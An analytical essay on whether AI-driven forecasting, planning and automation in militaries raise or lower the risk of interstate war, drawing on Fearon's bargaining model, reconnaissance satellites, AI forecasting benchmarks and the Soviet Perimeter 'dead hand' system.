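# Does AI-driven optimisation make war between states less likely or more likely?

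## The two arguments and the meaning of strategic stability

Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, pick targets, plan operations and advise commanders, and states may later use it in the systems that warn of nuclear attack. Security scholars disagree about how this affects the chance of war between states. Some expect better forecasts and planning to help rivals avoid wars that neither would have chosen had they foreseen the outcome. Others expect accidents, haste and false confidence to make war more likely. The dispute is about optimisation, which means using a machine to search for, or learn, the choice that scores best on a stated objective.

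A navigation app is an everyday example of optimisation. Its objective is travel time, and it searches many possible routes for the one with the shortest predicted time. Anything the objective leaves out, such as a school on a narrow street, has no effect on the result. The app also depends on its data. If its traffic forecasts are based on ordinary weekdays and a flood closes half the roads, the forecasts go wrong even though the software has not changed. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning that the situations in which a system is used differ from those it was built for or trained on.

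Automation bias is a user's tendency to accept a machine's output over their own judgement or other evidence. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives the example of drivers who follow a map app off a bridge. He also cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than participants without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

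### The hopeful argument

The case for optimism runs as follows.

1. War destroys value. Whatever the winner takes, the two sides together end up with less than if they had reached the same division by agreement.
2. Most disputes therefore have a bargaining range, a set of peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.
3. Rivals miss these settlements mainly because they misjudge each other's strength and resolve, or because they bargain badly.
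4. Machines can predict and bargain better than humans do.
5. Therefore rivals equipped with such machines will fight fewer wars.

The first premise is the least controversial. Fighting "costs blood and treasure" (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025, *Out of the Loop*), and a state that gets its way without force avoids those losses. For the premise about machines, *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina 2025) collects several proposals from other scholars: faster and more accurate analysis of an opponent's moves, more reliable detection of threats, software that helps diplomats work out a rival's motives and red lines, and help with checking compliance with arms control treaties. Horowitz adds that recognising a missile launch sooner could give a leader more minutes to think. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay expects AI to help less by forecasting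 than by mapping the many ways a crisis could escalate, including some that no staff would have had time to examine.

Zatsepina objects that these benefits need transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals seldom have. That seems right for treaty verification and communication between governments. It applies less to early warning, since a state can improve its own detection without trusting anybody.

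The argument depends more on its premise about why rivals miss settlements, and that premise is more doubtful. Some of rivals' mistakes arise because each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and better prediction might well help there. But a deal can also fail because one party will later have reason to break it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and accurately predicting the betrayal makes it worse.

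### The worried argument

The case for pessimism rests on three claims about optimised systems and one about nuclear war.

1. Optimisation trades frequent small failures for rare large ones.
2. Optimised systems fail under distribution shift, and a crisis between nuclear powers is rare enough that any system will meet its first real one unprepared.
3. Optimised systems suppress warning signals. The people who would have noticed a fault lose their posts or learn to defer to the output, and a long run of good results passes for proof of safety.
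4. Between nuclear-armed states, one large failure can outweigh every small failure avoided.
5. Therefore such systems can raise the risk of catastrophic war even while they improve average performance.

Invented numbers show how trading small failures for large ones could work. An office of human analysts makes one mistake a month, each doing 1 unit of damage, so 12 units a year. An automated replacement makes no small mistakes but has a 2 per cent chance each year of a failure that does 1,000 units of damage, which averages 20 a year. The replacement is worse on average, yet it has about an 82 per cent chance (0.98^10) of getting through a ten-year trial without a fault, and everyone involved would call that trial a success. If the large failure did 500 units of damage instead, the average would fall to 10 a year and the replacement would be better. Optimisation does not necessarily make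 this trade, and the trade is not necessarily bad, so those who worry about it have to show case by case that a system makes the trade and that the result is worse.

Charles Perrow's normal accident theory gives one reason to expect large failures. It holds that accidents are inherent in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part reaches the next before anybody can step in. Horowitz leaves open how far AI would push nuclear systems in that direction.

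He is more definite about distribution shift. Developers would have to use simulated data to train an algorithm that detects nuclear attacks, because there is no large collection of real ones to learn from. He also fears that states which trust such an algorithm completely will cut the number of watch officers, making it less likely that someone will recognise a false alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. Zatsepina describes a less visible problem with missing data. Governments keep much of the history of nuclear crises secret, so a system that learns from the public record can give skewed advice without its users knowing that anything is missing.

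Horowitz also gives the counterargument. Militaries want their weapons to work and test them strictly, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Tired or badly trained humans also make lethal mistakes, so the fair comparison is with them rather than with perfection. This is a good answer to ordinary defects, which testing can find, but a weaker one to distribution shift, because no test range reproduces a nuclear crisis. No living officer has practised on a real nuclear attack either, so the worried side also has to claim that humans improvise better than machines when information is incomplete. Horowitz accepts that claim.

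He himself thinks both camps may be right at different times. Users trust a technology too much while it is new, and he thinks AI most endangers stability during this period. After some disappointments they trust it too little, and may then ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match how well the technology performs.

### Two meanings of "removing inefficiency"

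People on both sides of the debate describe AI as a way of removing inefficiency from conflict, and the phrase has two senses. It can mean avoiding the waste of war, with rivals settling by agreement what they would otherwise have fought over. It can also mean fighting more efficiently, with fewer soldiers lost, fewer shells used per target and less time between finding a target and hitting it.

These can have opposite effects. A government that expects to lose less by fighting has less reason to accept a disappointing settlement, so any reduction in expected losses narrows the bargaining range. If machines mainly reduce the defender's losses, however, attack becomes less inviting. Speed brings a separate danger. It can make an army more efficient in the military sense while making its rival quicker to fire. Armies want to operate at what Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary,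 called "machine speed", because the side that decides faster can act before its opponent has reacted. According to Horowitz, a nuclear-armed opponent may fear losing a conventional war before its leaders have had time to think. It may then adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, or give field commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons.

### Strategic stability

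Judging whether a technology makes war more likely requires some measure of how close rivals are to war. Nuclear strategists use the term strategic stability, but they have never agreed on a definition. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013), James Acton reports three usages distinguished by the American arms control negotiator Edward Warner. The narrowest is that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. The broadest is a world in which states live in harmony, which is too vague to test anything against.

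Governments often use the term without saying what they mean by it. Acton finds that the United States is the most consistent and usually uses the narrow sense, while Russian usage is unclear and at times closer to the second sense. Washington and Moscow agreed on a definition in 1990. Dmitri Trenin (2019), in *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, recalls that it required that no country have a reason to launch a nuclear strike first. He wants a new definition that covers any military confrontation between nuclear powers. The 1990 joint statement, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability* reproduces in part, also included a pledge to make each side's forces more likely to survive an attack.

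The idea of strategic stability began with the problem of whether forces could survive an attack. Michael Gerson traces its history in *Strategic Stability*, a volume he edited with Elbridge Colby (Colby and Gerson, 2013). In the early 1950s, American war plans called for moving bombers to overseas bases within Soviet reach, where crews parked them close together and near the fuel. Albert Wohlstetter, a researcher at RAND, which advised the US Air Force, calculated that 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the B-47 bombers sent there. The stopgap was pre-emption. Bombers that could not survive an attack had to take off before it landed, so their vulnerability gave the United States a reason to strike first.

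In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that matching the enemy's arsenal does not deter him if he can destroy yours on the ground. Deterrence needs "a capability to strike second", which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Wohlstetter listed six requirements for this second-strike capability: a force must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, have the fuel to reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its target. Counterforce attacks, which target the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system, aim to stop his force from surviving or from receiving the decision to retaliate. The dangers that Manpreet Sethi expects from AI in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* include better tracking of hidden weapons, which threatens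 survival, and attacks on the communications that carry a launch order, which threaten command.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined how such vulnerability affects two governments that each have some small reason to fear an attack. Each knows that the other is also afraid and that fear makes it more likely to attack, which is a further reason to attack first. Schelling asked whether these compounding fears could trap even two rational players who understood their predicament. Crisis stability is the absence of this trap, meaning that the crisis itself gives neither side a reason to attack first.

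Oddly, a state can be safer when its enemy's missiles are harder to destroy. In his foreword to Colby and Gerson's volume, Schelling recalls that Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were making their missiles invulnerable. Some senators wondered why he did not prefer an enemy he could disarm. McNamara answered that the Soviets would not think of attacking unless they believed they were vulnerable to a first strike.

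Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure on rivals to expand or speed up their weapons programmes in response to each other. Acton regards it as the same phenomenon as crisis stability, but over a longer period. A state that fears an attack on its forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over years. In early 1962 Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had studied a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer, and this was part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba.

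Wohlstetter's alarm proved excessive in one respect, because the United States deployed Minuteman missiles and Polaris submarines from 1960 and its ability to retaliate was soon secure (The Defense Post, 2024). New technology can therefore restore stability as well as erode it. The central claim in Horowitz's forecast for AI is that the more confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the less reason it has to risk relying on unreliable automation.

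Stability in the narrow sense covers only one route to war. Wohlstetter himself, writing with Stephen Prowse in 1988, rejected the whole concept because he thought it traced war to a mistaken fear of attack, when states mostly fight over politics. Acton replies that nobody claimed otherwise, and that extra pressure to shoot is least welcome when a political quarrel has already turned dangerous. His answer is convincing, but stability in the narrow sense still doesn't guarantee stability in the broad sense. Schelling's foreword mentions analysts who worried about "too much stability": if neither superpower dared to use nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union might feel free to invade Western Europe. A study from NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, examines a version of this problem in present-day nuclear rivalries. AI could make a nuclear first strike less tempting while making conventional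 war more tempting.

States do not always want stability, either. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, recounts a memo that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons should aim to raise the risk for the Soviets so that they would back down. This is a problem for the hopeful argument, because a machine that bargains well for one state might recommend the same thing.

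### What can count as evidence

Horowitz holds that AI in the nuclear domain is too new for an empirical verdict, and that even a weak claim about its effect on stability is hard to support. Nuclear theory had little evidence to draw on even before AI. Keay notes in his RUSI essay that the whole theory rests on a handful of crises, some models and a limited number of war games. Any test of the two arguments therefore has to rely on past incidents, analogies with other fields, experiments and recent conventional wars.

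An incident can prove that a mechanism is possible, as when an early-warning system reports missiles that do not exist. Known incidents are weak evidence of how often such errors occur because, as Zatsepina stresses, the public may know of only a fraction of the close calls. Incidents are also easy to misread. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* faults Schelling and his colleagues for basing their ideas about surprise attack and arms races on a simplistic version of the past.

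Analogies provide evidence that nuclear history lacks. In financial markets, for instance, many automated systems react to one another at full speed with real money at stake. An analogy's usefulness depends on whether the same mechanism operates in both settings. A stock exchange can suspend trading when prices swing sharply, but no one has the power to halt two armies.

Experiments are better at separating cause from coincidence. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more believable, a question on which there is almost no historical data. They described an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia to British members of Parliament and to samples of the public, and varied the type of threat at random so that differences in the answers could be attributed to it. But respondents face no consequences for misjudging an imaginary crisis, so their answers may not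 show how governments would act in a real one. Experiments in which language models are the players are even weaker evidence of how governments would act.

Recent wars show AI being used in combat on a larger scale than any laboratory could reproduce. They are evidence of how AI changes the cost and speed of fighting once a war has begun, but only indirect evidence of why governments start wars.

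## Spy satellites and the claim that better information prevents war

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives a precise model of the hopeful argument's premises about wasteful wars and missed settlements. Fearon asked why governments that weigh gains and losses sensibly ever fight. Even if both sides expect to gain more from a war than they lose, a settlement in advance would still spare them the losses, so that expectation does not explain why they fight.

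### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a piece of territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B does with probability 1 − p. The war also causes losses of a to A and b to B, measured on the same scale as the territory's value. A's expected return from fighting is therefore p − a, and B's is 1 − p − b.

A negotiated division gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. A prefers the deal to war if x is greater than p − a. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, that is, if x is less than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − a and p + b to war. The width of this bargaining range is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from war, so such a division exists as long as they would lose something by fighting.

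Fearon illustrates this with two players and $100. If they can't agree on a split, each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player ($50 less the $20 fee), so any split that gives each more than $30 leaves both better off.

The model measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize. Two states that would gain little by beating each other have high relative costs, even if a war between them would kill few people. The more they value the prize, the lower their relative costs and the narrower the range.

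Fearon also assumes that the prize is divisible and that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their country's future. He defends the first assumption by pointing out that states can add money or other concessions to a deal. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon's treatment of each state as a single person who both decides on war and bears the losses is more doubtful. Real leaders can enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, and Fearon deliberately leaves such cases out. An AI forecast of defeat won't deter a ruler who expects even a lost war to strengthen his hold on power.

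### When two governments forecast differently

So far A and B have agreed about p. Now suppose the prize is worth 100, A puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, and B puts A's chance at 50 per cent. Each side would lose 15 by fighting. A expects 70 − 15 = 55 from war and will accept nothing less. B expects 50 − 15 = 35, so it will let A have up to 65. Any share for A from 55 to 65 avoids war, even though A and B disagree about A's chance of winning.

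If war would cost each side only 5, A will accept no less than 65 and B will concede no more than 55, so no settlement satisfies both and they fight. If they then adopt a shared forecast of 60 per cent, A will settle for 55 and B will concede up to 65, so both would again accept any settlement between those figures.

| A's chance of winning, according to A and B | Cost of war to each | Least A accepts | Most B concedes | Shares for A that avoid war |
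|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 15 | 55 | 65 | 55 to 65 |
| 70% and 50% | 5 | 65 | 55 | none |
| 60% and 60% | 5 | 55 | 65 | 55 to 65 |
| 60% and 60% | 15 | 45 | 75 | 45 to 75 |

When each side rates its own chances of winning higher than its rival does, they can settle only if the gap between their forecasts is smaller than their combined costs of fighting. Here the gap is 20 points, so they can settle if those costs total 30 points but not if they total 10.

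In this model, shared forecasts therefore help even when they are wrong. Two governments that both put A's chance of winning at 60 per cent will find a deal whether the true figure is 40 or 80. A more accurate forecast held by only one side may not help. If both governments start at 50 per cent with costs of 5, any share for A from 45 to 55 keeps the peace. But if a better forecaster raises A's estimate to 70 per cent and B learns nothing of it, no share is acceptable to both.

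The other lesson concerns cost. Cheaper war makes the same disagreement more dangerous, and armed forces are buying AI to fight more cheaply as well as to forecast better. A state could halve its disagreement with a rival and still be closer to war if the combined costs had fallen by more than half. (Whether automation really makes governments readier to use force is an empirical matter, on which the recent wars are the better evidence.)

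### Why governments don't simply compare notes

If both sides would gain from a common forecast, they have a reason to share what they know. Fearon's explanation of why they don't is the most important part of his article for anyone who hopes AI will prevent war.

He distinguishes three sources of conflicting forecasts. National pride may distort leaders' judgment, analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because war is complicated, or each government may have private information about its weapons, plans, allies or willingness to suffer. Good software could plausibly help with pride and complexity, provided leaders listened to it. Private information is a harder problem, because a government that holds it often has a reason to hide or distort it.

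His main example is Russia and Japan before their war of 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought their army would almost certainly beat Japan's. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds if it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service and a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. It also knew how far a decade of reform had improved its own army. Historians mostly agree that Japan would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar saw no need to offer one.

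Japan could not correct his mistake by talking. Russia had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. So the side with the better forecast could not share it. More intelligence might have prevented the war, but only if St Petersburg had received it.

The same difficulty affects statements about resolve. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German state secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was sincere, but it had little effect in Berlin because a bluffing government would have used the same words. A signal is believable only if it carries a risk or sacrifice that a bluffer would not accept. Mobilising troops is one such signal, but it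 can itself bring on the war.

### What reconnaissance satellites changed

Spy satellites are the closest thing to a historical test of whether better information prevents war. In *Spying from Space*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2021, the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke compared how often countries with and without reconnaissance satellites came under attack. They explain in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that they combined data on which countries had satellites with records of militarised disputes between states from 1950 to 2010, and controlled for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

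Countries that could spy from space were significantly less likely to be attacked in a major dispute. This doesn't show that owning satellites makes a country less aggressive. In a second article, for the political science site Good Authority, Early and Gartzke add that a limited test of commercial satellite images also pointed to a lower risk of aggression, although such images were widely available for only the last decade of their data. Neither article gives the size of the reduction in risk, so it is hard to compare the effect of satellites with that of, say, an alliance.

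The data have an obvious weakness, because the countries able to build satellites differ from others in many ways that may discourage attack, and controls remove only the differences that researchers have measured. But history gives the result some support. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that satellites gave Washington and Moscow unprecedented knowledge of each other and ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence.

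Early and Gartzke's explanation is that satellites make surprise attacks difficult. An army that has to mass in the open loses much of the advantage of attacking first, and a government that can watch its neighbour's bases has less reason to attack out of fear. Most spying fails once the victim discovers it and changes the lock or arrests the agent, but even though everyone knows about satellites, it is still very difficult to hide a tank division from them.

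States use public advantages differently from secret ones. If a spy discovers a gap in the enemy's defences, the spy's state can't use it as a bargaining chip, because the enemy would close the gap on hearing of it, so the state is tempted to save the secret for an attack. An advantage that both sides can see and neither can easily remove tends to produce concessions instead. Satellites may therefore prevent a war by making the weaker side give way, though the weaker side doesn't necessarily benefit.

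Satellite surveillance did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Early and Gartzke wrote their second article in early 2022, while Russian forces were gathering on the Ukrainian border. They observed that Moscow could not conceal the build-up, and that President Putin might hesitate because of the size of the invasion he would need without surprise. He invaded a few weeks later. One war can't refute a statistical tendency, and Early and Gartzke had cautioned that satellites show what a government is doing but not why. In a later piece, they argue that satellite images were helping Ukrainian soldiers prepare for Russian attacks, though this benefit to the defender came after deterrence had failed.

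In terms of Fearon's model, satellites improve both sides' estimates of the forces available at the start of a war. They reveal much less about how well those forces will fight, how long a population will hold out or what a leader will risk. An AI forecaster would have to improve estimates of these to add much to what satellites already provide.

### From photographs to forecasts

AI forecasts lack several features that made satellites stabilising. A photograph of a tank column is much more likely to persuade an opponent or a third country than a probability from a secret system trained partly on secret intelligence. Publishing the evidence behind the probability may also reveal how a government collected that evidence. Because the forecast is hard to share convincingly, the government may find it more useful for planning an attack than for negotiating.

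Even with satellites, one side can be better informed than the other. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, a US military study, describes how this happened in the Gulf War. Iraq had been buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. France then stopped selling them, and the United States had a temporary monopoly on reliable pictures of the battlefield. This helped the United States win, but it also left Iraq with a worse basis for estimating its own chances, instead of giving both sides a shared forecast.

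*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, an essay from a summer project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, applies the bargaining model to AI. Its author initially took the satellite finding as weak evidence that better information prevents war, and later became more sceptical. Governments want to avoid wasteful wars, but they also want good terms. A rival that can assess a government accurately will offer it worse terms if it is weaker than it looks, so governments have a reason to make their rivals' forecasts less accurate.

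The essay draws on a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states start with no private information but may choose to create some, for example by arming unpredictably and keeping their military programmes secret. If so, better prediction may set off a contest between forecasting and concealment in which neither side ends up much better informed. Spotting large objects by satellite was comparatively easy because they are hard to hide, whereas states can more easily fake military skill and the willingness to fight.

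The author expects these countermeasures to matter most between great powers, where prediction would change the risk of war little. A great power might predict a small state's behaviour better and so avoid some misjudgements. But according to the essay, small states may be less able to randomise their behaviour, and a great power that can predict their moves can attack them more cheaply. In the worked example above, cheaper war could undo the gain from better information.

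Even honest governments might not agree on a forecast. Each could run its own system and distrust the other's, particularly if neither could explain how its system reached a result. The essay compares this with the political quarrels over models during the pandemic. If one advanced system puts A's chance of winning at 70 per cent and another puts it at 50 per cent, the disagreement is no less dangerous than the same disagreement between two generals, and it may be more dangerous if each government becomes more certain of its own figure.

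AI could also make it harder to judge who would win a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses Fearon's model to study a possible war between humans and AI systems. He argues that the two sides can easily disagree about who would win, because the capabilities of AI systems are hard to measure and war with new kinds of weapons offers few precedents. This applies equally well to states whose armies rely on AI. Governments can't assess the quality of an enemy's planning software from orbit the way they can count its missiles.

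### What rivals already bargain away

Gartzke (1999), who also co-wrote the satellite study, raises a deeper objection in *War Is in the Error Term*. He points out that governments already take account of whatever they can predict about each other. If everyone knows that A is twice as strong as B, A gets a better deal and there is still no reason to fight. Only what the parties fail to anticipate can push them past the bargaining range. Gartzke therefore places the causes of war in the error term, which in statistics is the part of an outcome that known factors don't explain.

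He compares war to poker. If each player's hand never changed, the others would soon learn it, players with weak hands would stop betting and those with strong hands would win very little. The cards would still determine how the money was divided, but there would be no contest. Outside observers therefore shouldn't expect to predict which crises become wars much better than chance, unless they know secrets that the participants are keeping from each other.

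An AI forecast available to both sides can therefore change the terms of a settlement but have little effect on the chance of war, if it only repeats what they had already worked out. Similarly, once all investors have the same analysis of a company, its share price reflects that analysis and none of them can profit from it.

But better information can still matter under Gartzke's argument, because the size of the unexplained part can change. He accepts that war becomes less likely overall when some states manage to reveal how willing they are to fight. A correction to his original proof makes it possible to quantify this reduction.

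In Gartzke's example, A and B have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. War would cost A 20, and A makes a single demand that B must accept or fight. B knows its own cost of war, but A knows only that it lies between zero and an upper limit C, with every value equally likely. Gartzke had concluded that the probability of war was 1/2. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, found a mistake in the calculation. A has to allow for its own cost of war if B refuses, so it demands less, and the probability of war is 1/2 − 10/C.

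With an upper limit of 50 on B's cost, A's best demand is 65. B keeps 35 if it accepts and expects 50 minus its cost if it fights, so it fights whenever its cost is below 15, which happens 30 per cent of the time. If automation cut A's cost of war from 20 to 5, A would accept a greater risk of war because it would lose less by fighting. It would raise its demand to 72.5, and the probability of war would rise to 45 per cent.

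Suppose A has a forecaster that can narrow down B's cost. Take a determined B whose true cost is 10. Without the forecaster, A demands 65, and B fights and expects to end up with 40. If A learns that the cost lies between 5 and 15, its best demand falls to 55. B accepts and keeps 45, so there is no war and both sides are better off.

Without the forecaster, a reluctant B, whose cost is 25, accepts the demand for 65 and keeps 35. If A learns that B's cost lies between 20 and 30, A can demand 70 without risking war, and B keeps only 30. The reluctant B would not have fought in either case, so the forecaster only makes it worse off. This gives it a strong reason to imitate the determined B, both in its speeches and in whatever data A's system uses. If the imitation works, A can no longer tell the two apart, and the forecaster no longer helps the determined B avoid war.

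Gartzke's argument also depends on governments' beliefs being right on average. If leaders regularly overrate their own armies, a machine might correct errors that bargaining has not removed. I think the claim that better information prevents war is strongest here. But this version of the claim works only if leaders who are irrational enough to make predictable mistakes will still accept a correction.

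### How well machines forecast world events

Researchers now have a good deal of evidence on whether AI can forecast at all. They usually measure forecasts by the Brier score, which for a single question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecaster who says 80 per cent before an event that happens scores 0.04. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25.

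*Foresight Arena* (2026), which proposes a new test for AI forecasters, cites 2024 results from ForecastBench, a running set of questions about future events on which lower scores are better. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, scored 0.096, the general public scored 0.121, and the best language model without access to human forecasts scored 0.136. AI models have improved greatly since then.

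By November 2025, the technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had described its system's performance as indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The developers also assembled 322 questions relevant to policymakers and executives from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. All of the questions resolved after the models' training data ended.

That last precaution is important because a model may appear to forecast an event that it has already read about. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a study of how language models reason about a crisis as it unfolds, reviews research on this problem and reports that telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. It also cites an experiment in which models revised their forecasts too little and too inconsistently when new evidence arrived. That would be a serious fault in a crisis that changes by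 the hour, though a diplomat could tolerate it in a quarterly assessment.

Machines may be able to match good human forecasters despite the early scores. It is harder to tell whether success on these questions would help prevent war. Wars between states are rare, and it is easy to get a good Brier score when forecasting rare events. If 1 in 100 disputes leads to war, a forecaster who answers 1 per cent every time scores 0.0099, far better than any superforecaster on ForecastBench, without distinguishing dangerous disputes from harmless ones.

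In Fearon's model, the two sides need to agree on p, the probability that a given side would win a war, not on the probability that war will break out. Nobody can check a forecast of p when peace holds, because the war never takes place. A system could therefore have an excellent public record on elections, sanctions and ceasefires while its estimates of p remained almost untested. Military exercises and past wars offer some evidence, but the next war may involve different weapons, which is another case of distribution shift.

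AI may also add little where human forecasts are already good. *Foresight Arena* argues that busy prediction markets combine the judgements of many informed traders, so an AI agent's possible gain over them is small, around 0.01 to 0.03 on the Brier scale. Secret military questions have no such market, and a government whose advisers flatter it might gain much more from an independent forecast than an investor would.

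### Machines as mediators

There is no comparable measure of how well AI negotiates or mediates between states, so the case for it has to start from theory. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) surveys what any mediator could achieve and finds that it depends on what the two sides are hiding.

Suppose two states know the balance of military power between them, but neither knows how much the other fears war. An impartial mediator can then propose dividing the disputed prize in proportion to their strength. If one state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, it gets 60 per cent of the prize. Each state receives what it could expect to win by fighting and avoids the damage of war, so both accept the division however much they fear war. If neither gains by attacking first, they don't need an outside power to enforce the agreement.

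This is encouraging for machine mediation. The calculation is simple in the model but difficult in real negotiations, where territory, trade, prisoners and security guarantees must all fit into one package. Software that can search thousands of packages might find one that tired diplomats had missed. Such a search has some value because, as Fearon points out, linking issues can open a range of possible settlements in a dispute that seems indivisible.

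Baliga and Sjöström report that when military strength itself is private information, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if the parties can sign a binding treaty and neither benefits from striking first. A strong state will accept peace only if it gets a large share of what is in dispute. A weak state would like the same share, so it will claim to be strong. To discourage such claims, asking for more has to carry some risk of war.

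This result holds however clever the mediator is, because the parties still have reasons to lie. The mediator would have to establish their strength independently, for instance through inspections or sensors that both governments trusted. AI might make such monitoring cheaper, but a government whose chances depend on surprise would have reason to keep inspectors out, as Japan would have had in 1904. Even full inspections would not solve the commitment problem that arises when one side expects to grow stronger and later break the agreement.

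## Automated retaliation: the Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union tried to prevent war by automating part of its retaliation, whereas software that forecasts or mediates would do so by helping rivals reach a deal. Its Perimeter system, nicknamed Dead Hand, would get a launch order to Soviet nuclear forces even if an American attack had killed everyone with the authority to give it. This addressed one of Wohlstetter's requirements for a second-strike capability, that a surviving force must still receive a decision to retaliate.

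### How Perimeter reportedly worked

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of their study of automated threats, describe Perimeter's sensors and its check on the leadership. Horowitz describes the rockets that carried the order. Together they give this sequence:

1. The Soviet command switches the system on.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors watches for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
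3. If the sensors detect one, the system checks for a working communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link works, the leaders keep the decision. If it is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead too and hands launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.
5. Command rockets, which carry a radio message instead of a warhead, transmit the launch order to the commanders on watch.

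Accounts differ on several of these steps. In Horowitz's version, the system waits for an answer from the General Staff, and authority then passes to local commanders rather than to one officer in a bunker. He adds that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. Some of the evidence comes from interviews with Soviet insiders in 1990 and 1993. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) express no doubt that the Soviets deployed the system, and in their longer study they think some form of it may still be active.

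How automatic Perimeter was depends on how much freedom the officer in the bunker had. If he could refuse to launch, the system automated the handover of authority and left the launch to a human. If he only passed on an order the system had already produced, Perimeter was close to a fully automatic weapon.

American practice was more like Perimeter than the nickname suggests. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to others in various circumstances. The United States also had an automated system for transmitting launch orders, which a human had to activate. Perimeter went further because a machine determined when the delegation took effect. It used fixed rules, not machine learning, so engineers could at least list the conditions that would trigger it.

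### The case for a dead hand

The first benefit is deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surprise attack has a 60 per cent chance of killing every leader who could order retaliation. The attacker faces a 40 per cent chance of a nuclear reply. A dead hand that works nine times out of ten when the leaders are dead raises that to 94 per cent (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9), so killing the leadership gains the attacker very little.

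The second benefit is that a leader has more time to judge a warning. A leader who sees an ambiguous alarm may have only minutes to respond. If the attack is real and he waits, he may die before he can order retaliation, so he has a reason to fire on a warning that could be false. If he trusts the system to retaliate without him, he can wait to see whether anything explodes. Perimeter reacted to explosions, not satellite warnings, so a false alarm like the Soviet one of September 1983 would not have met its conditions.

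Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for an American version in a 2019 article on the website War on the Rocks, *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, and have since repeated the argument. In Schwartz and Horowitz's summary, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less and less time to respond to a first strike, and an attack might cripple the command network before the president could order retaliation. Lowther and McGiffin therefore thought the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence".

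Few scholars agree with Lowther and McGiffin. Even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who think AI can strengthen nuclear stability, want a human to make every decision about nuclear targeting and use. Lowther and McGiffin describe a real problem, which is getting an order through, but a president can also address it by delegating authority to officers or building sturdier communications. An automated system meant to win back lost minutes by reacting to signs of an incoming attack would also give up Perimeter's best safeguard, which was to wait for explosions.

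### Error, hacking and secrecy

Unrelated faults are unlikely to meet both of Perimeter's conditions. If false sensor readings and breakdowns of the link each occurred independently on one day in 1,000, they would coincide about once in 2,700 years. But a single event could meet both conditions. A terrorist's nuclear bomb in Moscow would set off the sensors and might also cut off the leadership. Even with every sensor working properly, the system would prepare to retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Only the officer in the bunker could prevent retaliation, with very little information and perhaps no one to call.

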